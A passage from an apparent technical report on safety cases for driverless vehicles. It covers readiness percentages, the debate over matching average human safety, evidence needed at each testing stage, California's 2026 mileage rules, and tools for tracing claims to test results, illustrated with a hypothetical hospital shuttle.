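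Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* describes how staff "close" a claim. They first define what evidence would be enough. Teams across the company then collect it, and specialists called safety case leads assess it. A lead can ask for more evidence, and the claim is closed once the lead is satisfied. Setting this standard first matters because a team under pressure to launch may otherwise accept whatever evidence it has.

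As part of its evidence, Aurora simulated fatal collisions that had occurred on the I-45 highway in Texas, with its software in place of the human driver who had initiated each one. It found that none of the collisions would have happened. This suggests that the software avoids those drivers' mistakes, but it provides little evidence about whether the software makes different ones.

According to Aurora, a board of senior leaders can approve a completed safety case, attach restrictions or postpone operations. The chief executive, Chris Urmson, takes part in the final launch decision, which also covers commercial performance and legal questions. Aurora rehearsed the whole process several times before the real decision, partly to make sure it would not produce a "go" by mistake.

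Unlike Waymo, Aurora published a number, its Autonomy Readiness Measure, before its launch. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2024) defines it as a weighted measure of completeness across all the claims in the safety case, but does not give the weights. Kodiak, another driverless truck company, later adopted a measure with the same name. Kodiak's *Best of 2025* defines it as the percentage of claims and evidence that are "materially complete".

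| Date | Aurora, Dallas to Houston | Kodiak, long-haul |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-January 2024 | 93% | |
| End of October 2024 | 97% | |
| End of January 2025 | 99% | |
| November 2025 | Already in service | 78% |
| February 2026 | | 84% |
| End of July 2026 | | 91% |
| End of August 2026 | | 93% |
| Early November 2026 | | 99% |

The first figure comes from Aurora slides (2024), and most of Kodiak's figures come from a Kodiak press release (2026). *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Wallace, 2026) reported the last figure.

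Aurora had planned to launch by the end of 2024, but when it announced the 97% figure that October, it moved the date to April 2025. It still had to validate some driving on surface streets and around rarer kinds of roadworks, and to close some claims about backup systems. *Aurora Autonomous Trucks Are Delivering Without a Driver* (Lockridge, 2025) reported the launch on 1 May 2025. By then the trucks had covered just over 1,200 miles with nobody on board, according to FleetOwner. That distance is far too short to estimate a crash rate, so the decision had to rest on the safety case.

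Aurora also tracked the share of commercial loads that needed no on-site help. It was 80% in the third quarter of 2024, and the company expected about 90% at launch. A software fault in the first two weeks of October lowered the fourth-quarter average to 79%, compared with 88% for the rest of that quarter. A company can therefore have finished nearly all its safety case arguments while a new fault is stopping its trucks. The share doesn't measure safety directly either, because it falls when a truck needs help with a flat tyre but not when a truck overtakes dangerously and needs no help.

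### Is a safety case that is 99% complete nearly good enough?

The claims in a safety case support the top claim together, and one false claim can be enough to make the system unsafe. A percentage obscures this because it makes the remaining 1% seem unimportant.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the hospital shuttle's safety case has 100 claims and the team has closed 97 of them. Each false claim among those 97 would lead to 0.1 more serious injuries per 10 million km. The three open claims concern the backup brakes, pedestrians hidden by parked vehicles, and the remote operator's stop button, and each would lead to 10 more over the same distance if it were false. The safety case is 97% complete by number of claims, but only 24% complete (9.7 out of 39.7) when claims are weighted by the injuries that could follow if they were false.

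The actual lists of open claims show that this concern is reasonable. At 97%, Aurora still had open claims about redundant systems. At 99%, Kodiak still had to verify its primary and backup controls, validate its simulation, and finish safety assessments and some documentation. An open claim about a truck's backup brake controller could matter more than dozens of closed claims, because the backup prevents a crash if the main controller fails on a motorway.

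A claim can also close late for harmless reasons. Some checks have to wait for the final software, and Aurora says it had planned to do parts of its surface-street work later. The percentage of claims closed is the same whether the last open claim involves a dangerous unsolved problem or a report that needs a signature. A list of the open claims, with the harm that could follow if each were false, would be much more informative.

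The percentage also depends on the size of the list. If the shuttle team discovers five new hazards and adds a claim for each, its figure drops from 97% to about 92%, although the team now understands the shuttle better. Managers who expect the number to rise every month may discourage people from looking for new hazards. Aurora and Kodiak each published figures that rose every time. They may have added few new claims, or closed them as fast as they added them, but readers cannot tell which from the figures alone.

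A company can also reach 100% sooner by covering fewer driving conditions. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025) scheduled the launch for April and validated driving at night and in rain for the second half of 2025. Starting with easier conditions is sensible, as long as everyone understands that "complete" refers only to those conditions. But it makes the percentages hard to compare between companies. Kodiak gained six percentage points in about ten weeks in the autumn of 2026, while Aurora took over nine months to gain four, but this does not show that Kodiak did more work.

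Aurora said that it would not launch until the safety case was closed, and it did not launch at 99%. The measure helped managers and investors follow progress but was never a pass mark. Kodiak also plans to finish its safety case before it launches. On 1 December 2026, *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) described the company as nearing its first driverless highway service.

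Claims may be closed without enough evidence. Edge Case, a safety engineering company, reviewed the structure of Aurora's entire safety case and a sample of claims that Edge Case chose, and concluded that evidence supported them. An outside review is valuable, but a sample can miss weak claims. If three of the shuttle's 100 claims had weak evidence, a reviewer who examined 20 at random would have a 51% chance of missing all three. A reviewer would do better to concentrate on the claims that would lead to the most harm if they were false.

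### Is it enough to be safer than human drivers on average?

Many people in the industry would judge acceptable risk by comparing driverless cars with human drivers. They argue that if the cars cause less harm overall, companies should deploy them, because delay leads to avoidable deaths. In 2017, a German government ethics commission proposed a version of this standard, which engineers call "positive risk balance".

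Releasing driverless cars once they are somewhat safer than human drivers could save lives that would be lost while waiting for a better car. Suppose they could replace a billion miles of human driving a year, with 20% fewer deaths. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving would lead to 12 deaths a year and driverless cars to 9.6, so each year of waiting would mean 2.4 more deaths. But nobody would know at launch that the reduction was 20%. Kalra and Paddock calculate that detecting a reduction of that size takes 11 billion miles, which would be eleven years of such driving.

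Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that a better average safety record is necessary but not sufficient. One objection is that an average can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. They quote an earlier researcher's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but the pedestrians never agreed to take on extra risk to make car occupants safer.

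The comparison can also credit the software with safety that comes from other features of the car. Suppose ordinary cars cause 100 deaths over some distance, and new cars with automatic emergency braking cause 80 when people drive them. A driverless version of the new car causes 90. It is 10% safer than the average car but more dangerous than the same car with a human driver. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy", because the benefit of the braking system offsets the failings of the automated driver.

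Another objection is that a low average crash rate does not excuse negligence, such as when a driverless car runs a red light and kills someone in a crossing. A human driver could not escape blame for that by pointing to decades of careful driving. Koopman and Widen propose that a driverless fleet should do better than human drivers both in the crashes it causes and in its crashes overall. The overall measure includes crashes that other people cause, so it would give credit for defensive driving.

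The same software drives every car in a fleet, so a faulty update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could affect hundreds of cars at once. Human drivers do not all develop the same fault at the same time, and an average from ordinary days may give little warning of a failure shared by many cars.

In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman argues that the public will judge each crash separately. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi ran over the pedestrian and stopped, then set off again with the person trapped underneath. Koopman thinks that people will ask whether they would have done the same, and that no statistic will help a company when the answer is obviously no. This prediction about public opinion could be right even if the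 public's standard is poor. A fleet that prevents many deaths in ordinary crashes but occasionally makes a bizarre mistake might still be worth having.

Waymo replies that a developer should require both good averages and good conduct in individual situations, and it calls the choice between them a "false choice". The twelve criteria answer some of the objections. They include separate assessments of vulnerable road users and traffic law, so the safety board sees more than the overall crash rate.

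Koopman and Widen still disagree with Waymo about how to combine the results. Koopman and Widen want an acceptable vehicle to meet every criterion at once. Waymo has a target for each criterion but makes an overall judgement, in which one failing indicator rarely decides the outcome. If a release halved total injuries but was slightly worse than human drivers around cyclists, Koopman and Widen's approach would require the company to fix the problem or keep the cars away from cyclists. Under Waymo's approach, the board might do the same or might accept the result, and outsiders cannot predict which without knowing the targets.

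Requiring a release to meet every criterion can also keep a very safe fleet off the road, because with enough categories of road user, the fleet will look worse than human drivers in one of them by chance. A workable compromise is to investigate any bad result, and to hold back the release if engineers find a real pattern that they could correct at reasonable cost. The standard of "absence of unreasonable risk" arguably requires this already, since it is hard to call a known and easily corrected danger reasonable. But Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, interprets the standard as requiring only that a vehicle is not dangerous enough to be recalled.

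The argument that delay leads to more deaths also assumes that driverless cars are the way to reduce road deaths. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. That is a good reason for governments not to neglect those measures, but it matters less when deciding on a particular release, because a city can redesign a dangerous junction whether or not driverless taxis use it.

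## How does the required evidence change from prototype to commercial service?

Developers of a driverless vehicle must decide several times whether to let it do something riskier than before, and the launch is the last of these decisions. They first decide whether to build a prototype, then whether to drive it on a closed course, and then whether to test it on public roads with a safety driver, a trained person who sits at the controls. Later they decide whether to remove the safety driver. Each step needs its own claim because both the danger and the protection against it change. The table follows the hospital shuttle through five milestones. All shuttle details and numbers in this section are illustrative.

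| Milestone | Claim at issue | Evidence available | What still protects people | What would block progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | A shuttle could be made acceptably safe on this route | Hazard analysis, a study of the site, comparison of possible designs | Nothing is moving yet | A hazard that no practical design controls |
| Closed-course testing | Engineers can test the prototype without hurting anyone | Simulations, and bench tests of the brakes and stop button | A fence, dummies in place of pedestrians, an engineer at the stop button | A stop button that sometimes fails |
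| Public testing with a safety driver | The driver can correct the shuttle's mistakes in time | Track results, driver training records, trials in which engineers trigger faults | The driver, low speed, few vehicles | Drivers who react late or stop paying attention |
| Driverless testing | The shuttle is acceptably safe by itself in a small trial | Scenario and fault tests, recordings from supervised driving, rehearsals with remote staff | Backup systems, remote staff, a narrow operational design domain (ODD) | Mistakes that only the safety driver prevented from injuring someone |
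| Commercial service | The whole service stays acceptably safe at full scale | Results of the driverless trial, maintenance and incident records | The same safeguards, plus monitoring and the power to suspend service | Problems that grow with the fleet, such as too few remote staff |

### What a safety driver changes

During supervised testing, the safety case depends largely on the driver. Suppose the shuttle's software makes an average of one mistake per 1,000 km that would injure someone if the driver didn't correct it, and the driver corrects 99 of every 100. The shuttle would then injure someone once per 100,000 km on average, and would have an 82% chance of completing 20,000 km of tests without injuring anyone. Without the driver, it would injure someone once per 1,000 km on average. An injury-free test record is therefore good evidence that supervised testing was safe, but almost no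 evidence that driverless operation would be safe.

Better software can even make supervised tests more dangerous, because people find it hard to stay alert when they rarely have anything to do. If the software improves to one dangerous mistake per 10,000 km, but the bored driver corrects only 80% of its mistakes, the tests will injure someone every 50,000 km, twice as often as before. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone.

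The case for supervised testing therefore needs evidence about the test drivers. California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026, and the state Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* sets conditions for these drivers. They must have held a licence for three years and have no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years. Their training must match their experience to the technical maturity of the system they supervise.

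Some evidence from supervised driving carries over. Recordings capture what the software did up to the moment the driver took over, and engineers can simulate what would have happened next. But they have to guess how other people would have reacted. A pedestrian might have jumped clear if the shuttle had kept going, or might not have noticed it.

Counting takeovers is less useful because a cautious driver takes over more often than a relaxed one. California used to require companies to report every time the automated system disengaged. The state's DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it dropped these reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report takeovers in response to a system failure, defined as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. This excludes precautionary takeovers, but it could also exclude some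 dangerous ones. If the shuttle's detector misses a person and the driver brakes, a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned because the camera and computer worked normally.

The Waymo safety case described in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) covers only the driverless taxi service. The paper excludes supervised testing with human specialists and refers readers to a separate publication on it.

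### Preliminary, interim and operational safety cases

British defence projects have long developed their safety cases in stages. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, summarise the three versions that Kelly described:

| Version | When the project produces it | What it might contain for the shuttle (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | After engineers define and review the system's requirements | A claim that the shuttle will stop for people, and a plan for supporting it |
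| Interim | After the initial design and first validation work | Braking calculations, early track results and a list of missing evidence |
| Operational | Before the system enters service | Complete evidence that the shuttle meets its requirements |

An early version of the safety case exposes flaws while the design is still easy to change. If its argument depends on detecting pedestrians hidden from every sensor by a parked ambulance, the developers can lower the shuttle's speed or ask the hospital to move the parking bays. If they notice the flaw only after building the shuttle, they will be tempted to argue that it is minor.

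Loba and colleagues say that many people in the car industry still treat the safety argument as a task to finish before release. They cite a warning that engineers who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around the evidence they have. For example, a shuttle team with 2,000 summer recordings might write a claim that those recordings can support and forget to consider winter.

To prevent this, Loba and colleagues propose a life cycle for the argument, with phases called baselining, evolution and continuous maintenance. They derived its requirements from published development processes and from experts. The argument has to evolve during design, mature through revisions and stay up to date after deployment. They illustrate the life cycle with an argument about what a vehicle does when it leaves its ODD. The proposal is sensible, but one worked example cannot show that it leads to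 better safety cases or safer vehicles.

The defence stages also do not fit road testing perfectly, because a driverless vehicle is tested around the public long before its operational safety case is finished. Developers can note in an interim case that evidence about wet-road braking is still to come. That is acceptable while engineers work on the design, but it does not justify driving the shuttle among patients in the rain. The developers therefore need a case for the eventual service, which can have gaps for years, and a smaller case for each test, which must be complete before that test begins.

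### Waymo's safety determination lifecycle

Waymo's 2023 lifecycle continues after launch. Favarò and colleagues divide it into three perspectives on safety:

- **Safety as an emergent development property.** Engineers build safety in while they design the vehicle and its operations. They start by specifying the vehicle, how it will operate, its ODD and the intended scale of deployment.
- **Safety as an acceptable prediction and/or observation.** At a readiness review, Waymo predicts how one configuration will perform in one deployment and decides whether to approve it.
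- **Safety as continuous confidence growth.** After approval, staff monitor whether the fleet performs as predicted and look for new dangers. As the miles accumulate, Waymo becomes more certain about the true level of risk.

The readiness review has to rely on prediction because the new release has not yet carried members of the public without a human at the controls. Favarò and colleagues accept that building high confidence from crash records will take years, so a vehicle enters service while confidence is still growing.

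The review also covers how well the company can respond to events, which becomes harder as a service grows. Suppose a power cut stops 100 taxis at once, and five remote staff need two minutes to help each one. The last taxi waits 40 minutes, perhaps in front of a fire station. A trial with five taxis would not reveal this problem, because each taxi would get help immediately.

### Technology readiness levels

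Engineers often describe the maturity of a technology with a scale that NASA devised in the 1970s. At level 1 of the modern version, researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 6, engineers have demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment, and at level 9 the finished system has operated successfully in missions. The scale helps managers avoid building a project around a component that has worked only in a laboratory.

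In 2022, Alexander Lavin and colleagues adapted technology readiness levels to machine learning. Their scale runs from 0 to 9, with a review at each level and a written record of the component's intended use, data and known limits. A project can also move back down the scale, because a model can work well in service until the data change and may then need retraining.

A high readiness level shows that a system has worked, but not how rarely it fails. NASA's Space Shuttle had completed 24 missions and met the description of level 9 when Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. By the zero-event reasoning used for road deaths, 24 successes in a row show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one flight in eight would end in disaster.

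A vehicle can be below level 9 even when all its parts are at level 9. The hospital shuttle's brakes, cameras and computers might each have worked for years in other vehicles, while the combination has never carried a passenger.

### What regulators ask for and how companies decide

Abeywickrama and colleagues held a workshop in September 2024 where six British regulators described the evidence they would like to see early in a robot's development. They published the results in January 2025. The regulators covered workplace safety, nuclear power, railways, shipping, aviation and the environment. After their representatives gave talks, groups discussed four inspection robots, which worked beside railways, in a radioactive room, underwater and in the air.

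Participants considered an early safety case vital. They wanted it to include hazard and security analyses and a record of the alternative designs engineers considered. This record helps show that the chosen design reduces risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It is also hard to produce honestly later, because a company that has paid for one design has an incentive to find fault with the others. Participants thought the amount of evidence should match the complexity of the robot's task, and that tests should take place in restricted environments before wider deployment.

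They also asked for tests showing that a robot's safety system is independent of its AI. The nuclear robot in the discussions has a separate software agent that checks whether the robot is obeying its safety rules and intervenes if it is not. Engineers can formally verify this agent, but the robot's mission still depends on assumptions, including that somebody supplies a detailed map of the inspection points and that radiation levels stay stable once the robot enters the room. An early safety case can simply list these assumptions, but before the robot enters service, its operators need evidence that they hold.

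Abeywickrama and colleagues combined the answers to keep the six bodies anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether one body or all six wanted a particular kind of evidence. The answers also mainly cover kinds of evidence, so a developer could follow all this advice and still not know how many tests would be enough.

Companies struggle with the same question. *In the Driver's Seat*, published in July 2026, reports on interviews of about an hour each with nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, each at a different company. They worked in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium. The researchers grouped their answers into themes.

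The interviewees decided in different ways when a system may move to the next stage, and none described a single threshold. One compared results with requirements set before testing, while two used measures of performance and coverage to decide whether they needed more tests. Two relied partly on engineering experience when the boundary was unclear. One described phased releases, each with a mileage target, but another said it was hard to know how much road data would be enough to show that a system was mature.

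Two interviewees said that time and resources affect how much testing teams do. According to the study, these limits can force teams to accept known weaknesses. A weakness that is acceptable on a closed course, where a fence keeps people away, may be unacceptable on a public road. A team that accepts a weakness because of a deadline should at least record which protection makes it tolerable, so that nobody removes that protection at the next stage.

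The study shows that these practices exist, but a sample of nine people is too small to show how common they are. The researchers recruited seven of them through existing contacts, and none of the nine worked in the United States, where Waymo and Aurora operate. Still, their answers help balance the orderly accounts that companies publish of their own procedures.

### California's rules for each phase

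California has made the order of the phases a legal requirement. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the rules on 28 April. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a driverless commercial service. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the requirements for the commercial permit. The minimum distances, in miles, are:

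| Vehicle | With a safety driver | Driverless testing | Total before driverless service | Supervised miles to change a driverless testing permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Heavy (10,001 pounds or more) | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |
| Low-speed | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

Companies testing heavy vehicles can drive up to four fifths of each required distance outside California, in the same or comparable conditions. The low-speed category is meant for places such as campuses, but it covers only vehicles with a top speed above 20 and up to 25 miles per hour. The hospital shuttle, at 20 km/h (about 12 miles per hour), is too slow to qualify. On public roads in California, its four vehicles would need about eight months to complete each phase, compared with seven weeks if they were fast enough to qualify.

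Before any public testing, a company must test its vehicles in controlled conditions that resemble each intended operational design domain (ODD) as closely as practicable. It must also describe its safety case in every permit application, including the first. The description has 14 elements, but the four covering the ODD, remote operations, interactions with emergency services, and misuse by passengers are required only when there is no safety driver. The ODD exemption is strange because a safety driver also needs to know which conditions the system can handle, although other parts of the rules partly cover this.

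The department asks for a description of how the evidence supports the case, not for all the evidence, which it expects to be technical and voluminous. It also removed the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case because it expects companies to keep refining the document throughout the system's life. Officials can consult outside experts when they review a safety case. But Covington, a law firm that advises vehicle companies, points out that the rules do not define the "unreasonable risk" that companies must rule out. A company can therefore meet the mileage requirement without knowing whether the rest of its evidence will be enough.

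Seven kinds of change reopen a driverless testing permit. The company must apply again if it wants to:

- change the level of automation;
- drive on a new type of road;
- raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour;
- enter a new geographic area;
- change its days or hours of operation;
- remove or modify a restriction on driving conditions;
- add a different make or model of vehicle.

The company then has to drive the extra miles listed in the table with a safety driver and submit a new description of its safety case. These requirements follow the principle that a change of context can undermine the old evidence. They are also easy to enforce, because anyone can see whether a taxi is operating at midnight.

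A company that wants to test for an extra hour each evening has to drive another 25,000 supervised miles, but it can replace its pedestrian detector without amending its permit, because new software is not on the list. A retrained detector could change the risk far more than an extra hour of operation, but requiring 25,000 miles for every update would be impractical for a company that releases software many times a year, and would discourage it from correcting faults. The department had proposed that companies submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change, but dropped the idea after commenters objected that "material" was unclear and that the work could be burdensome. It can still request the safety case when it investigates an incident.

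### What do 50,000 miles show?

The mileage requirements are far too low to show that a vehicle is as safe as a human driver. If a car completes 50,000 driverless miles without an injury crash, its developers can be 95% confident only that it has fewer than 60 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71. A car with nine times that crash rate would have about a 5% chance of completing the distance without an injury crash, and a car with three times that rate would have a 37% chance.

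Only the second half of the 100,000 miles for light vehicles directly measures how often the car injures people when driving by itself, because a safety driver supervised the first half.

For heavy vehicles, 500,000 miles without a death would show with 95% confidence that they kill fewer than one person per 167,000 miles. Americans drive about 500 times that distance for each road death. The distances are much better suited to finding common problems:

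| How often a problem occurs | Chance of seeing it in 50,000 miles | Chance of seeing it in 500,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Once per 10,000 miles | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| Once per 100,000 miles | 39% | 99% |
| Once per million miles | 5% | 39% |
| Once per 83 million miles (roughly the human death rate) | 0.06% | 0.6% |

A car that gets stuck once per 1,000 miles would get stuck about 50 times during a 50,000-mile phase, giving the company and the department plenty of cases to examine before paying passengers depended on the service. A minimum distance also stops a company from going straight from a closed course to a driverless launch.

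Under the rules, the distance is not a statistical test. A company can have crashes during its 50,000 miles and still apply for the next permit. It has to submit crash reports, records of hard braking, and records of either system failures or, for a driverless commercial permit, occasions when a vehicle became stranded. The department then decides whether the results are good enough. The minimum is easy for a large operator to meet, since a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers 50,000 in about two hours.

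The miles must also cover the intended ODD, but the rules set no minimum for each condition within it. If 1% of a light vehicle's driverless testing takes place in heavy rain, the company will have 500 miles of evidence for that condition. Even with no injury crashes in those miles, the company could not rule out a rate of one every 170 miles in heavy rain.

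## Which tools keep claims, requirements, tests and results linked?

By the time a vehicle enters commercial service, its safety case may depend on thousands of results from different teams, test sites and software versions. Safety cases can be huge even for older kinds of system. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) mentions one for air traffic control that runs to more than 500 pages and refers to about 400 other documents. If the developer changes a component, somebody has to find every claim that depended on the old one.

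This is much easier if the project has good traceability, the ability to follow recorded links from a hazard to a requirement, a design element, a test, a result and a claim, and back. All hospital shuttle details and numbers in this section are illustrative.

### The trace graph

Engineers can store these links as a graph, in which each item is a node and each link has a type. Part of the shuttle's graph might look like this:

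| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: stop for a person in the lane 20 m ahead | controls | Hazard: the shuttle strikes a pedestrian |
| Requirement: report the person in at least 5 of 14 frames | refines | Requirement: stop for a person in the lane 20 m ahead |
| Pedestrian detector, version 12 | implements | Requirement: report the person in at least 5 of 14 frames |
| Test: recorded approaches | checks | Requirement: report the person in at least 5 of 14 frames |
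| Result: 2,000 successes in 2,000 approaches | came from | Test: recorded approaches |
| Result: 2,000 successes in 2,000 approaches | used | Detector version 12, camera firmware 4.1 |
| Claim: the detector meets its requirement | rests on | Result: 2,000 successes in 2,000 approaches |

An engineer can trace a claim to the exact camera firmware behind it in two steps, or start from the firmware and find every claim that depends on it. The links have types so that a computer can distinguish a test that checks a requirement from a document that only mentions it.

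With the links in place, a computer can answer questions that would take days to answer from documents:

| Question | What the computer looks for | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| Which requirements are untested? | Requirements that no test with a result checks | Nobody has tested whether the shuttle waits for a person to leave the lane before it moves off |
| Which claims rest on outdated results? | Results that used a different version of a relevant component from the one in the release candidate | The claim about stopping on the ramp rests on tests of last year's brake software |
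| Which tests serve no requirement? | Tests with no "checks" link | A test with wheelchair users |

A query that finds a test with no requirement may have found a missing requirement rather than a wasted test. For example, an engineer may have added the wheelchair test because it seemed important, but somebody forgot to write the requirement. The query for untested requirements should report failed tests separately, or a requirement that the shuttle has never met will look the same as one it meets every time.

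### A camera firmware update

Suppose the camera's manufacturer releases firmware 4.2, which changes how the camera adjusts exposure and removes noise. The detector and driving software stay the same. The trace graph should identify this evidence:

| Evidence | After the update | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 recorded approaches | Suspect | Firmware 4.1 produced the images |
| Detection distances from 200 wet-road runs | Suspect | The detector may now notice people later |
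| Measured frame rate of ten per second | Suspect | Extra processing may slow the camera |
| Reaction time of half a second | Suspect | Images may arrive later |
| 30,000 simulated runs | Suspect | The simulated camera imitates firmware 4.1 |
| Check that the training images match service conditions | Suspect | The detector learned from images with the old processing |
| Braking distance of 5.2 m after the brakes engage | Stands | The camera plays no part once braking starts |
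| Proof that the software commands the brakes after five reports | Stands | The proof starts from the detector's reports |

To clear the first item, the team needs new recordings, unless it kept the raw sensor data and can run the new firmware on that data. Playing the 2,000 recordings through the shuttle's computer again would not work, because the old firmware processed the images in them.

Some of the other items are quick to check. If the update delays each image by a tenth of a second, the shuttle travels another 0.56 m before braking and stops in about 8.6 m, well short of a person 20 m away. If the frame rate falls to eight per second, the camera takes only 11 frames between 20 m and 12 m, which gives the detector fewer chances to make its five reports. The engineers then have to revisit the requirement.

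Links should lead to individual results. The wet-road test report contains both detection and braking distances. If the graph links only to the whole report, the computer will mark all of it as suspect, and the team will either repeat the braking tests unnecessarily or learn to ignore the warnings.

The graph can also miss claims that an update affects. Remote staff watch the shuttle through the same camera, so the update could affect the claim that they can see a person lying beside a door. If nobody recorded that the staff's display depends on the camera, no query will find that claim.

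### From data set to trained model

An engineer can link the rule "brake after five reports" to the code that implements it, but nobody can point to the numbers inside a neural network that make it recognise a wheelchair user. The links for a learned component therefore run through its data, from recordings to labels, then to a data set, a training run, the trained model, the compressed copy in the shuttle and its test results.

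If an audit finds that a contractor labelled people on trolleys as luggage throughout June, the team can follow the links to list every data set that contains those labels, every model trained on them, every shuttle that runs those models and every claim that relies on them. The team can identify each file by its hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters the file. This is more reliable than using a name such as "detector_final", which does not show whether two files are the same.

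ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, names nine safety properties of data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) translates them into things a reader can look for in a data set's documentation:

| Property | What to look for | Shuttle example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labelling rules, quality checks or a measured error rate | A second person checks a sample of the labels |
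| Completeness | Coverage targets, or checks for missing details | Every recording states the weather and time of day |
| Correctness | Evidence that the data match what they are meant to represent | Artificial rain affects the camera like real rain |
| Independence | A rule for dividing the data, and a search for overlaps | No approach appears in both the training and verification sets |
| Integrity | Protection against corruption and processing errors | Hashes match after copying |
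| Representativeness | Comparison with the operational design domain (ODD) | The images include enough low winter sun |
| Temporality | A plan for data that go out of date | The team marks recordings made before the hospital moved its ambulance bays |
| Traceability | Records that let someone reconstruct how the team used the data | Each training run has a list of its files |
| Verifiability | Objective checks that a computer can run | A script searches for overlaps before each training run |

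Traceability makes it possible to check several of the other properties. For example, the training and verification sets have to stay separate. The shuttle's camera takes 14 frames of each approach, so if the team divided the images at random, frames of the same person a tenth of a second apart would end up in both sets. A script can find this overlap only if each image is linked to the approach it came from.

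Regulators may start to use the same list. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, describes a proposal for guidance on AI in vehicles that would use the nine properties throughout verification. The proposal would also have developers check periodically whether real conditions still match the data, and re-evaluate the safety argument if they don't.

If the detector misses a person on a trolley, the graph can show that the detector was trained on the June labels, but even perfect records would not show whether those labels caused the failure. To find out, the team has to correct the labels, retrain the detector and test it again.

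### A common format: SACM

A diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) usually identifies evidence with a label written for human readers, such as "wet-road braking report". *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is a problem for automation because a computer cannot use the label to open the report or tell whether someone has replaced it.

The Object Management Group, an industry standards body, publishes the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a standard format for safety cases. People who worked on GSN and other notations helped develop it. An SACM file can contain separate packages for the argument, the terms used in it, and the artifacts it relies on, such as reports and models. An artifact entry can record a file's location and format. Elements in one package can cite elements in another, so a claim can point to a particular spreadsheet row. A shared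 format should let a company and its assessor use different tools on the same safety case.

### ACCESS on an underwater vehicle

ACCESS is a method for developing a system around its safety case. Its supporting tool, ACME, stores arguments in SACM. Wei and colleagues applied ACCESS to an underwater vehicle for inspection and light maintenance work. An onboard safety controller slows the vehicle when it gets close to an obstacle.

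In ACME, engineers can attach to each artifact a small program that opens the file, checks something and returns true or false. One such program reads a spreadsheet of possible component failures in the power supply of the vehicle's proximity sensor. In the published extract, the safety-related parts have a combined failure rate of 129 per billion hours, including 8.5 that would violate a safety goal without any protective mechanism catching them. The program calculates 1 − 8.5/129, or 93.4%, and compares it with a target of 90%.

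Suppose an engineer then chooses a cheaper microcontroller whose memory protection catches 90% of faults instead of 99%. The uncaught rate rises to 17.5 and the score falls to 86.4%. The next time someone evaluates the safety case, the rule returns false and ACME marks the evidence as faulty. With ordinary documents, the argument would still cite the changed spreadsheet without any warning. ACME can also rerun mathematical proofs. When the researchers deliberately introduced an error into one, an error marker appeared on the evidence that cited it.

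Wei and colleagues timed three engineers, each using a different method on the same two subsystems:

| Method | Power supply of the underwater vehicle | Navigation unit of a search-and-rescue robot |
|---|---|---|
| Text documents | 505 minutes | 1,143 minutes |
| General modelling tools | 262 minutes | 502 minutes |
| ACME | 87 minutes | 105 minutes |

The engineer who used text documents did only five of the method's seven steps, because the last two need a computer-readable safety case. On the power supply, the same five steps took 505, 185 and 83 minutes.

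These differences are large, but only one engineer used each method, so the trial can't separate the tool's effect from the engineer's. The engineer using ACME also finished two checking steps in four minutes, compared with 380 minutes by hand. Four minutes seems too short to write new rules and models, so the engineer may have reused some. The trial also didn't measure whether the three safety cases were equally good.

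ACME evaluated the largest real collection of models, with 5,689 elements, in about four seconds. An artificial collection of 5.7 million elements, made by copying those models, took 48 seconds, and another a hundred times larger failed to load.

The method also includes checks while the vehicle operates. In a simulation, ACME checked every 50 milliseconds that obstacle readings fell within plausible ranges, such as a distance of no more than 50 m in either direction. This would catch a reading of 500 m but not a failed sensor that reported zero for everything, because zero is within all the ranges.

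The rules are also software, so engineers have to check them. Wei and colleagues describe one rule as examining three parts of the controller's design, called t4, t5 and t6, but the printed code fetches t4, t6 and t7. This may only be a misprint, but in a real project the same mistake could make a rule return "true" after checking the wrong part of the design.

### The Evidential Tool Bus on valet parking

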